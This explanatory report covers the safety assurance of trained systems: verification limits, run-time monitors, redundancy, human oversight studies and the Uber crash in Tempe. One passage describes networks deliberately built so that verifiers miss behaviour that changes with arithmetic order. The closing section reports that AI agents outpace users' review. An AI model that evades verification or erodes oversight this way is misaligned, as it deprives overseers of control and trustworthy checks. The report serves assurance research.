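A radius of 0.69 is still small. If the change is spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, each value can change by less than half of one brightness step out of 255. With 100,000 copies, $R$ rises only to about 1.0. More noise would also increase $R$, but the network would then have to recognise people in noisier pictures. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network by itself, so a car that certified each of its 30 images a second with 1,000 copies would have to run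 the network 30,000 times a second.

### No formula for a pedestrian

Engineers could write requirements for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. They could also write them for the networks that Collins Aerospace supplied to VNN-COMP, because these estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. One requirement is that the estimate moves in the right direction when certain readings shift by 5% to 20%.

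The pedestrian detector's inputs are pixel values. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety requirements concern objects and where they are. No one can write a formula that picks out all the images containing a person, which is largely why the manufacturer needs a trained network.

Verifiers therefore usually prove local robustness. They take one labelled photograph and show that the network's answer stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount, such as 8 brightness steps. This addresses a real hazard, since faint camera noise was enough to change a network's label from "water bottle" to "bubble". But the proof covers only small changes to that one photograph. Adding reflective strips to a person's coat, or moving the person half a metre to the left, changes thousands of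 pixels by much more than the limit. If a person detector misses someone in the original photograph, a verifier may prove that it also misses them in every slightly altered copy.

Researchers have responded by describing larger changes with a few numbers. In one set of 21 VNN-COMP questions, a second network, the generator, draws a road scene for the classifier from the distance to the car ahead and four numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier can then vary these five numbers instead of the pixels. The winner proved the property in eight questions and refuted it in 12. Several tools settled all 60 similar questions about a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, proving the property in 59. These proofs hold for every image the generator can draw within the stated ranges. As with any simulator, developers can only find out through tests whether real cameras produce the same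 images.

Another set of questions uses images calculated from a detailed 3D scan of a room. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but only for camera rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree or movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 60 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

### Rounding on the real processor

Most proofs are about an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but real processors round. In a common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. If the processor subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Processors that do many additions at once may do them in different orders, so the same calculation can give different results.

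Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to find inputs that violated a verifier's robustness claims about an ordinary trained network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that the problem remains even when a verifier handles its own rounding correctly, because the installed network may still calculate differently from the ideal one. They built networks that change their behaviour depending on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and none of the verifiers they tested detected this.

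Those networks were deliberately sabotaged. In an honestly trained network, rounding should matter mainly when a property holds by a very narrow margin, so engineers can require the proof to leave some margin. Szász and colleagues mention another solution, fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit. VNN-COMP no longer counts a counterexample as a refutation if it works only because of a numerical tolerance.

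If a system has few inputs, engineers can also round each one to a limited set of values before passing it to the network. They can then run the network on every combination, and if they use the aircraft's own processor, the results include the rounding in its arithmetic. This may be practical with five inputs, but an image has far too many combinations.

### Proofs about the whole control loop

A collision-avoidance network can give acceptable advice at each moment and still fail to keep two aircraft apart, because each turn changes the situation for the next decision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore argues that a safety proof must include the aircraft's motion. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) included that motion in its analysis of a version of the prototype with rounded inputs.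 It worked backwards from collisions to check whether the system could reach them, and found the system unsafe. The ten properties from 2017 had not been enough to establish safety.

Methods that calculate a system's motion forward in time usually cover a limited period, and their approximation errors accumulate. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids this by starting from an existing mathematical proof of which actions are safe in each situation. The verifier then only has to check that the network always chooses a safe action, and the guarantee has no time limit.

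VNN-COMP also includes control loops. Two tools settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simulated drone, with 68 proofs and 12 refutations. The simulation used a small network trained to imitate the physics of the drone's motion, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that imitation is accurate.

These methods work for controllers that receive a few measured quantities. For the braking system, Zheng and colleagues' approach would be to prove what can feasibly be proved and state the rest as an assumption. At 60 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 17.4 metres to stop, and it travels another 8.3 metres during a half-second delay. Engineers can therefore prove that the car stops in time for a stationary person 30 metres ahead, provided that the detector reports the person within half a second and the brakes deliver that force. They can verify the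 hand-written braking code under this assumption, but evidence that the detector meets it has to come from tests, or from a monitor that detects violations during the drive.

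## How can the surrounding design contain a wrong output?

Engineers can't prove that the pedestrian detector will report every person in time, but they can design the rest of the car on the assumption that it will sometimes fail. An assessor then has to trust a small amount of conventional software and hardware instead of a network's millions of weights.

In run-time assurance, an independent monitor checks the trained function during operation and switches to a safe fallback when limits are crossed. The best-known form is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running.

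### Four parts

In the braking system, the trained function consists of the camera network and the code that acts on its boxes. A conventional monitor receives distances and speeds from a separate radar and calculates how much room the car has left. A switching rule compares that room with the distance the car needs to stop. If the car is running out of room and is not yet braking, the rule cuts off the trained function and starts the fallback, which brakes hard until the car stops.

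The designers also have to decide when to switch back. If the monitor returns control the moment the danger has passed, the system may flip back and forth between the two controllers, which can make it unstable. A common remedy is to require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

The aviation standard for such designs, ASTM's *F3269-21* (2021), allows run-time assurance to replace or supplement evidence from the design phase. Its examples include an autopilot based on machine learning and a system that prevents an aircraft from flying into the ground.

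When a monitor guards a trained function, much of the proof of safety concerns the monitor. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by aircraft manufacturers and suppliers together with FAA and NASA staff, recommends giving the monitor an assurance level that matches the severity of the failures it guards against, even if the trained function has a lower level. This arrangement is attractive because the draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE does not cover trained components above level C. Manufacturers also hope the monitor will save work later. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the goal of updating the trained function of an unmanned aircraft without recertifying the whole vehicle, provided the FAA accepts the monitor and the architecture.

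The monitor and the fallback have to keep working when the trained function crashes or sends nonsense, so AVSI wants them to have their own sensors, power and computing. Nesti and colleagues put the network on the same chip as the trusted monitor and fallback, but isolated the two sides with a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into separate machines. The trusted side controlled the sensors and motors, so the monitor could also take over when the network's answer was merely late, which happens because graphics processors are fast on average but vary in their timing.

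### Switching early enough

The fallback works only from some situations. Nesti and colleagues demonstrated this with a pole balanced on a rotating arm: their simple controller could keep the pole upright if it was nearly vertical, but not once it had tipped too far. The monitor must therefore switch before the system leaves the region from which the fallback can recover. For a car at speed $v$ with braking deceleration $a$ and a total delay $L$ before the brakes act, that region consists of all distances $d$ with

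$$d \ge vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The car, braking at 8 metres per second squared from 60 km/h, needs 19.0 metres to stop if the delay before braking is 0.1 seconds and 25.7 metres if it is 0.5 seconds. The table shows what happens when a person is standing still in the road.

| Distance at which the monitor orders braking | Delay of 0.1 s | Delay of 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | Stops 11.0 m short | Stops 4.3 m short |
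| 25 m | Stops 6.0 m short | Hits the person at 12 km/h |
| 20 m | Stops 1.0 m short | Hits the person at 34 km/h |
| 15 m | Hits the person at 29 km/h | Hits the person at 47 km/h |

The trained function normally brakes when impact is 1.5 seconds away, or 25 metres at this speed. A monitor with the shorter delay can wait about a third of a second after that point to see whether the car reacts. With the longer delay, it would have to brake before the function it supervises. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the car is outside the recoverable region from the start, and the monitor can only reduce the speed of the impact.

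The same formula gives the highest speed at which a monitor can guarantee a stop, if $D$ is the distance at which it is certain to detect an obstacle:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

*Perception Simplex* (2022) describes a monitor of this kind that uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A geometric algorithm separates obstacles from the ground, and its designers could calculate how tall an object must be to be detected at a given distance. With their simulated sensor, the algorithm was guaranteed to detect the back of a car, 0.75 metres high, from about 21 metres away, which limited their hypothetical car to 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. They assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, although the worst delays they measured add up to almost 0.05. Using the measured delays lowers the limit by only about 1 km/h, but a delay of half a second would lower it to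 53 km/h.

In the simulations, the researchers made the neural network miss a vehicle standing in the car's path. The monitored car did as well as one that braked from the first instant when it was driving below the speed limit, but it crashed more often above the limit. The researchers also ran the algorithm on recordings from 16 real drives in clear weather, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic check flagged 163 possible misses. After inspecting them, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into several boxes, which left no real misses. The miss rate could still be as high as 0.04% even if all these cases were independent, and they are not, because many are successive views of the same object.

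The guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away, so it does not cover a pedestrian walking into the road. The braking system could use such a monitor as a backstop for people already in the vehicle's lane, but its makers would need other evidence for everyone else.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors examine the network's input instead of the car's surroundings. They look for images unlike the training data, on the assumption that the network is less reliable on such images. There are three common methods.

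One measures distance in feature space. Before a network gives its answer, it reduces the image to a list of numbers called features. Engineers record the average $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $s_j$ of each feature over the training images, and for a new image with features $z_j$ they calculate

$$\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{z_j-\mu_j}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

Suppose there are two features with averages of 2 and 10 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 4. An image with values of 4 and 12 is then 4.0 units from the average, almost entirely because of the first feature. The weakness is that the features come from the network being checked. If it has never learned to distinguish reflective strips from street lights, an image of a person wearing them may have ordinary feature values.

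Another method uses reconstruction error. A second network learns to compress training images and rebuild them, and engineers treat a badly rebuilt image as unfamiliar. SMIRK, a research prototype for pedestrian braking, has an input monitor of this type. However, one unusual person in a large, otherwise normal street scene may add little to the total error.

The last method compares several models and raises an alarm when they disagree. An alarm based on disagreement between a pair of the 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds would miss about half of the pictures of objects in unusual positions and go off on a quarter of the ordinary ones. Two pedestrian detectors that differed only in their seeds should disagree less often than these networks, which had to distinguish many kinds of object.

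Results depend heavily on how many false alarms a product can tolerate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for these detectors, sets each alarm to catch 95% of anomalies and then counts how many normal cases it flags. A useless detector would flag about 95% of them. *RAPT* (2026), which tests humanoid robots in simulation, instead allows false alarms in only 0.5% of runs and measures the share of anomalies detected. Its new detector caught a share 34 percentage points higher than the best existing method did. Several older methods separated normal from abnormal runs reasonably well overall but detected far fewer anomalies under this limit. A good average score, such as a high AUC, is therefore weak evidence that a detector is usable in a product.

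For a camera, even a 0.5% false-alarm rate per image would be too high, because at 30 images a second it means nine false alarms a minute. Engineers could require ten suspicious images in a row, which would remove most isolated alarms but delay detection by a third of a second, during which a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 5.6 metres. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) analyses this trade-off mathematically for software that predicts where other road users will go. The monitor compares each prediction with where they actually went and checks for a lasting rise in the error. As with the camera, making false alarms less frequent generally slows detection.

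Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows forest scenes in which two earlier methods labelled ordinary tree trunks as unknown objects. Conversely, a network can miss a person in an image that resembles thousands of its training images, and none of these detectors is designed to detect that error.

### Limits on outputs

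A simpler safeguard restricts what the trained function may do. The braking code could limit the camera network to gentle braking, say 2 metres per second squared, until the radar confirms that something is there. If the radar check takes half a second, braking for a shadow slows the car by less than 4 km/h, and the driver behind has little to react to.

When the person is real, the limit means the car needs 23.4 metres to stop from 60 km/h after the network's first command, compared with 17.4 metres at full braking. Output limits also don't help when the network misses a pedestrian, because "no one in the way" is always a permissible output.

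### Redundant sensors and models

A second detector can compensate for the first one's errors, but the rule for combining them determines which hazard becomes rarer. Suppose each misses 2% of pedestrians, independently of the other. If the car brakes when either detects someone, it misses only 0.04% of pedestrians, but it brakes for the false detections of both. If it brakes only when both detect someone, false braking becomes rare, but the miss rate rises to almost 4%. With three such detectors and a majority vote, the car misses about 0.12%.

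These figures no longer hold if the detectors fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Three cameras protect against a broken cable, but low sun can affect all three at once. Running copies of the same software helps even less, because every copy has the same faults. *GURU* (2026), which applies the simplex pattern to teams of AI agents, cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where these shared software faults are the dominant common-cause concern. The established defence is diversity, meaning different designs for the same task. For trained models, that could mean different sensors and separately collected data. AVSI doubts that developers could make two or three trained models independent enough for voting to work, and earlier experiments with conventional programs support that doubt.

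The same problem affects a monitor. Suppose the trained function fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures. If the misses are unrelated to the cause of the failure, a dangerous failure gets through once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that 5% of the failures have a cause, such as heavy spray, that also blinds the monitor. It still misses 1% of the rest, so the rate becomes

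$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) = \frac{0.0595}{1{,}000}$$

or about once in 16,800 hours, roughly six times as often.

| Share of failures that also blind the monitor | Monitor misses 1% of the rest | Monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 100,000 hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 hours | 1 in 91,000 hours |
| 5% | 1 in 16,800 hours | 1 in 19,600 hours |

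With a 5% overlap, a monitor that is ten times better reduces the rate by only 14%. Reducing the overlap helps far more, but it is hard to show that the overlap is small. By the zero-failure bound, engineers would have to observe about 300 real failures, none of which blinded the monitor, to claim with 95% confidence that the overlap is under 1%. At one failure per 1,000 hours, this takes 300,000 hours, as long as it would take to demonstrate a rate of 1 in 100,000 for the whole car without analysing its parts. Inserting artificial failures is quicker, but it cannot reveal an overlap. If an engineer deletes a pedestrian from the network's output on a clear day, the radar still works perfectly. Engineers therefore have to argue for independence mainly on physical grounds, such as that radar does not depend on street lighting.

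### False alarms and borrowed perception

A monitor that reliably prevents collisions can still make a vehicle impractical by stopping it unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested a LiDAR monitor in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each set-up. When the trained driving system failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, the car crashed in every run without the monitor and in none with it. When the obstacle was harmlessly in the next lane, the car finished all ten runs without the monitor but only one with it, because the monitor kept ordering emergency stops. Each run ended when the car stopped, so in real traffic it might have driven on, but the stop could have caused an accident if another vehicle was behind it.

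Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the trained function rarely fails. Suppose the function fails once every 1,000 hours and the monitor brakes needlessly once every 10 hours. Each year, an owner who drives 300 hours would get 30 needless emergency stops, compared with about one useful stop every three years.

Bansal and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the monitor the lane markings that the trained system had detected. The car then finished 70% of the runs, still without a collision. Safety standards generally forbid a monitor to rely on unverified information like this. The researchers proved that the original guarantee, which covers only faults in obstacle detection, still holds if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection uses the other's output. It doesn't hold if the monitor uses output from a processing step that feeds the function being monitored.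 Their definition of independence still allows two functions to share a source, and here both outputs came from one network using the same camera and LiDAR data. An assessor should therefore want evidence that an unusual image can't corrupt both.

For some tasks, no independent check exists. A radar can confirm that something is in the road, but it can't read the speed limit on a sign. AVSI notes that a conventional monitor works only if the function can be performed with conventional inputs, and that many companies want machine learning for functions that can't be. Its report suggests monitoring the consequences of an output where possible. For example, an aircraft's monitor may be unable to tell whether a network has classified an object correctly, but it can check that the aircraft stays a safe distance from the object if another sensor detects it.

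### When there is no simple safe state

An aircraft that has just touched down can't just stop, as a car in town usually can. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines this situation for the FAA, using a hypothetical system that keeps a landing aircraft on the runway's centre line. The system has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that rejects unfamiliar images. If all three results disagree for ten consecutive cycles, the flight computer announces a failure.

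The hazard analysis classified both a wrong output and the loss of all three outputs as catastrophic. Rejecting a doubtful image therefore removes one hazard but contributes to the other. The channels would also share weaknesses. The network that Paul and colleagues studied had a mean squared error four to six times as large at night as in other conditions, and darkness affects every camera on the aircraft. If darkness shifted all three estimates in the same direction, they would agree and the computer would give no warning.

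AVSI uses the term "steering problem" for deciding what to do after an alarm, and says it attracts little research because each application needs its own answer. A satellite, for example, can point its antenna at Earth and wait for instructions. On an aircraft, several monitors may go off together and call for conflicting manoeuvres, so designers also have to analyse the monitors in combination.

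In aviation, planning these responses is part of contingency management. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA flight tests with small drones in which a safety function, separate from the autopilot, assessed risks and could carry out a contingency either automatically or through the pilot. The FAA study *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work from September 2021 to September 2024, assessed run-time assurance and contingency management alongside other methods. It concluded that assurance frameworks and certification processes need significant advances before trained systems can safely take on critical functions in aircraft. It recommended new AI-specific standards and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people and AI work together. Research on how they work together matters here because many designs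 without a safe state end by handing control to a person, who may have only seconds to understand what went wrong.

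## How often do people catch a trained system's mistakes?

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. A person checks every decision, catches 70% of the errors and mistakenly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. This person corrects 70 of the 100 errors but wrongly changes 495 of the 9,900 correct outputs. Only 12% of the 565 overrides are right, and the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 525, or from 1% to about 5% of the total.

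If $e$ is the model's error rate, $c$ the share of errors the overseer catches and $w$ the share of correct outputs the overseer wrongly overrides, the final error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)w$$

Oversight reduces errors only if $ec$ is greater than $(1-e)w$, so more than half of the overrides have to be right. In the table, the overseer stays the same and the model changes.

| Model's error rate | Share of overrides that are right | Error rate with the overseer |
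|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 5% | 42% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 61% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 78% | 10.0% |

This overseer helps only if the model is wrong in more than about 6.7% of cases. With the model that is wrong in 1% of cases, even an overseer who caught all 100 errors would do harm by spoiling 495 correct decisions. To help, the overseer would have to wrongly override fewer than 0.7% of correct outputs, or check only the doubtful ones. If the 500 most doubtful cases contain 60 of the 100 errors, checking just those leaves 80 wrong decisions instead of 100.

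The calculation assumes that the overseer always replaces a wrong output with the right one, that all mistakes do equal harm, and that the overseer performs the same whatever the model. Mistakes rarely do equal harm, and if an uncorrected error is more than about seven times as harmful as a wrong override, the original overseer is worth having after all. Experiments also suggest that an overseer's performance varies with the model.

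### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The clearest estimate of it in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each shown with a suggested rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

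| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly after a correct suggestion | Rated correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, which would explain some of the gap, but these figures do not show how they would have done without any suggestion. The AI was a sham, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and products in clinical use make far fewer errors. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced readers, but it does not measure how often this happens in a hospital.

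People may defer to advice whatever its source. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A much larger experiment found that the source mattered, but only for one kind of error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a grade of 5 out of 10. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with its five answers marked correct or incorrect. Some saw an exercise that deserved an 8, and the others saw one that deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI system.

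When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. The average error was 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and background. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

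The label mattered less than the wrong grade itself. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the harsh grade came from a colleague, nearly half of that error remained on average, even though the list made the fair grade easy to work out. With lenient grades, about 60% of the error remained. The AI label had its clearest effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

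Training people does not reliably prevent such errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect.

### Ignoring good advice

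People also reject advice that would have helped them. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

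The professionals followed the fair model and the discriminatory model equally often, but not very often. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The advice still shifted their choices. They favoured women without a model, neither sex with the fair model, and men with the discriminatory model.

Gaudeul and colleagues call this aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But a model can skew thousands of decisions even if people reject much of its advice, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight is effective. The experiment is a less clear test of whether people can stop discrimination, because it paid participants according to how well the applicants they chose did sums or repaid a loan. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model, so some may have noticed the bias and accepted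 it to earn more.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that an AI's predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. In a trial with 50 physicians that Sánchez reviews, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians failed to benefit, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

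### Errors that raise no alarm

An overseer can examine a wrong suggestion, but when a detector misses a pedestrian or a tumour, the overseer has to spot it without a prompt. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. An assessor who tested the readers only without AI would therefore overestimate how many of its misses they would catch when using it.

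The study was small, and its test set deliberately contained many AI errors, so it cannot show what happens when errors are rare. In ordinary use they may be very rare. At one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, a driver using the hypothetical braking system would have to step in only about once every three years. It is hard to stay alert for that long with nothing to do, and attention can lapse within minutes, as it did before the first fatal crash between a self-driving test car and a pedestrian.

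### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second loop of an established test route. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The table also draws on accounts of the NTSB's findings by Fortune (2019) and Smart Cities Dive.

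| Time before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detects the woman before she enters the car's lane; the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looks away from the road for an extended period as the car approaches |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Changes the classification several times and never predicts that she will cross the car's path | Looks towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone |
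| 1.2 seconds | Identifies an imminent collision but does not start emergency braking | Still looks down |
| About 1 second | | Looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | | Begins to steer left |

The car approached the woman at 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and Fortune reports that it was not designed to account for jaywalkers.

By the time the software identified the emergency, avoiding the woman would have required harder braking than the software was allowed to apply. Uber had also ruled out automatic emergency braking that would only soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator to brake in that case. At 45 mph, a car travels about 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared from that distance would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 10 mph, or 30 mph if the brakes had taken half a second to act.

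At first detection the car was about 110 metres away, and a driver who needed two seconds to react could have stopped in about 66. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber had removed other safeguards before the crash. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off when its own software was driving and did not fully replace them. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber officials said that Volvo's and Uber's systems were incompatible at the time. Five months before the crash, Uber also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving that person to compensate for software that its developers expected to fail sometimes.

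The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (a decline in attention when an automatic system usually works) as contributing causes. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The board described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so a manufacturer should treat it as a foreseeable hazard, whatever blame the operator deserves.

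Uber later made the Volvo's safety functions available while its own system was driving. It told investigators that its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The revision would have corrected this failure, but it doesn't show how well an operator would handle the next one.

### Losing the skill to step in

Even an attentive overseer may lose skill through lack of practice. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Trained models can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

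Budzyń and colleagues, whose 2025 study Sánchez reviews, examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced such a model. They counted only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the model was introduced and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reports that the rate fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

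Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the study did not randomly assign patients or doctors. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier in one of them. Three months of records also cannot show whether any loss of skill lasted.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

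| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall in the odds of detection of up to 24%, but not one as large as the main Polish estimate of 31%. The trial may also have had little chance of finding skill loss in this group, because AI did not improve their results and so they may not have relied on it much. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase. Together, the two studies make skill loss a plausible hazard, but its size is still unknown.

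### When people and models do better together

The strongest favourable evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of breast screening in 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system marked any suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Radiologists still made the decisions.

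Sánchez reports that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and required 44% less reading work. The final results address the concern that radiologists might overlook more of the cancers the AI had missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

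| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI-supported reading and 93 without it. The difference could be chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The upper end is just below the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as the acceptable limit, so they can claim that AI-supported reading is not much worse on this measure, but not that it is better. The higher sensitivity is statistically significant. The trial covered one AI system in one country and did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

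MASAI also shows why the harm of each error matters when assessing human oversight. Of 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, about 8 had cancer. The radiologists missed between 1 and 2 of them and recalled about 15 healthy women for further tests. Recalling nobody would have produced fewer errors in total, so screening is worthwhile only because missing a cancer is much worse than recalling a healthy woman.

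The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in that study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. This suggests a small gain from keeping a person involved, though the margins of error overlap. For colonoscopy, *Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 20% and cut the share of missed adenomas by 55%.

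Results across many tasks are less favourable. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference. Working together tended to reduce accuracy in decisions and improve results in creating content. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

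This does not contradict MASAI, which found that radiologists supported by AI did better than other radiologists. An AI can improve a person's work even if that person makes the AI less accurate. Comparing radiologists with and without the AI helps a hospital decide whether to buy it. But when a manufacturer claims during certification that human review will make the AI safer, the relevant comparison is between the AI alone and the AI with review.

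A person is more likely to improve the result if they have information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists performed better when given information about the patient's context, but not when given the AI's predictions. Sánchez suggests that ease of checking also matters. A radiologist can quickly look at a marked spot on an image, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly.

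### Do better models make oversight harder?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents weaken human oversight. These systems carry out tasks in many steps, such as writing and running code, often with little human involvement. The user sets the goal, approves actions and has to judge their consequences. But agents produce plans, tool commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and users who face repeated requests start approving them without close attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

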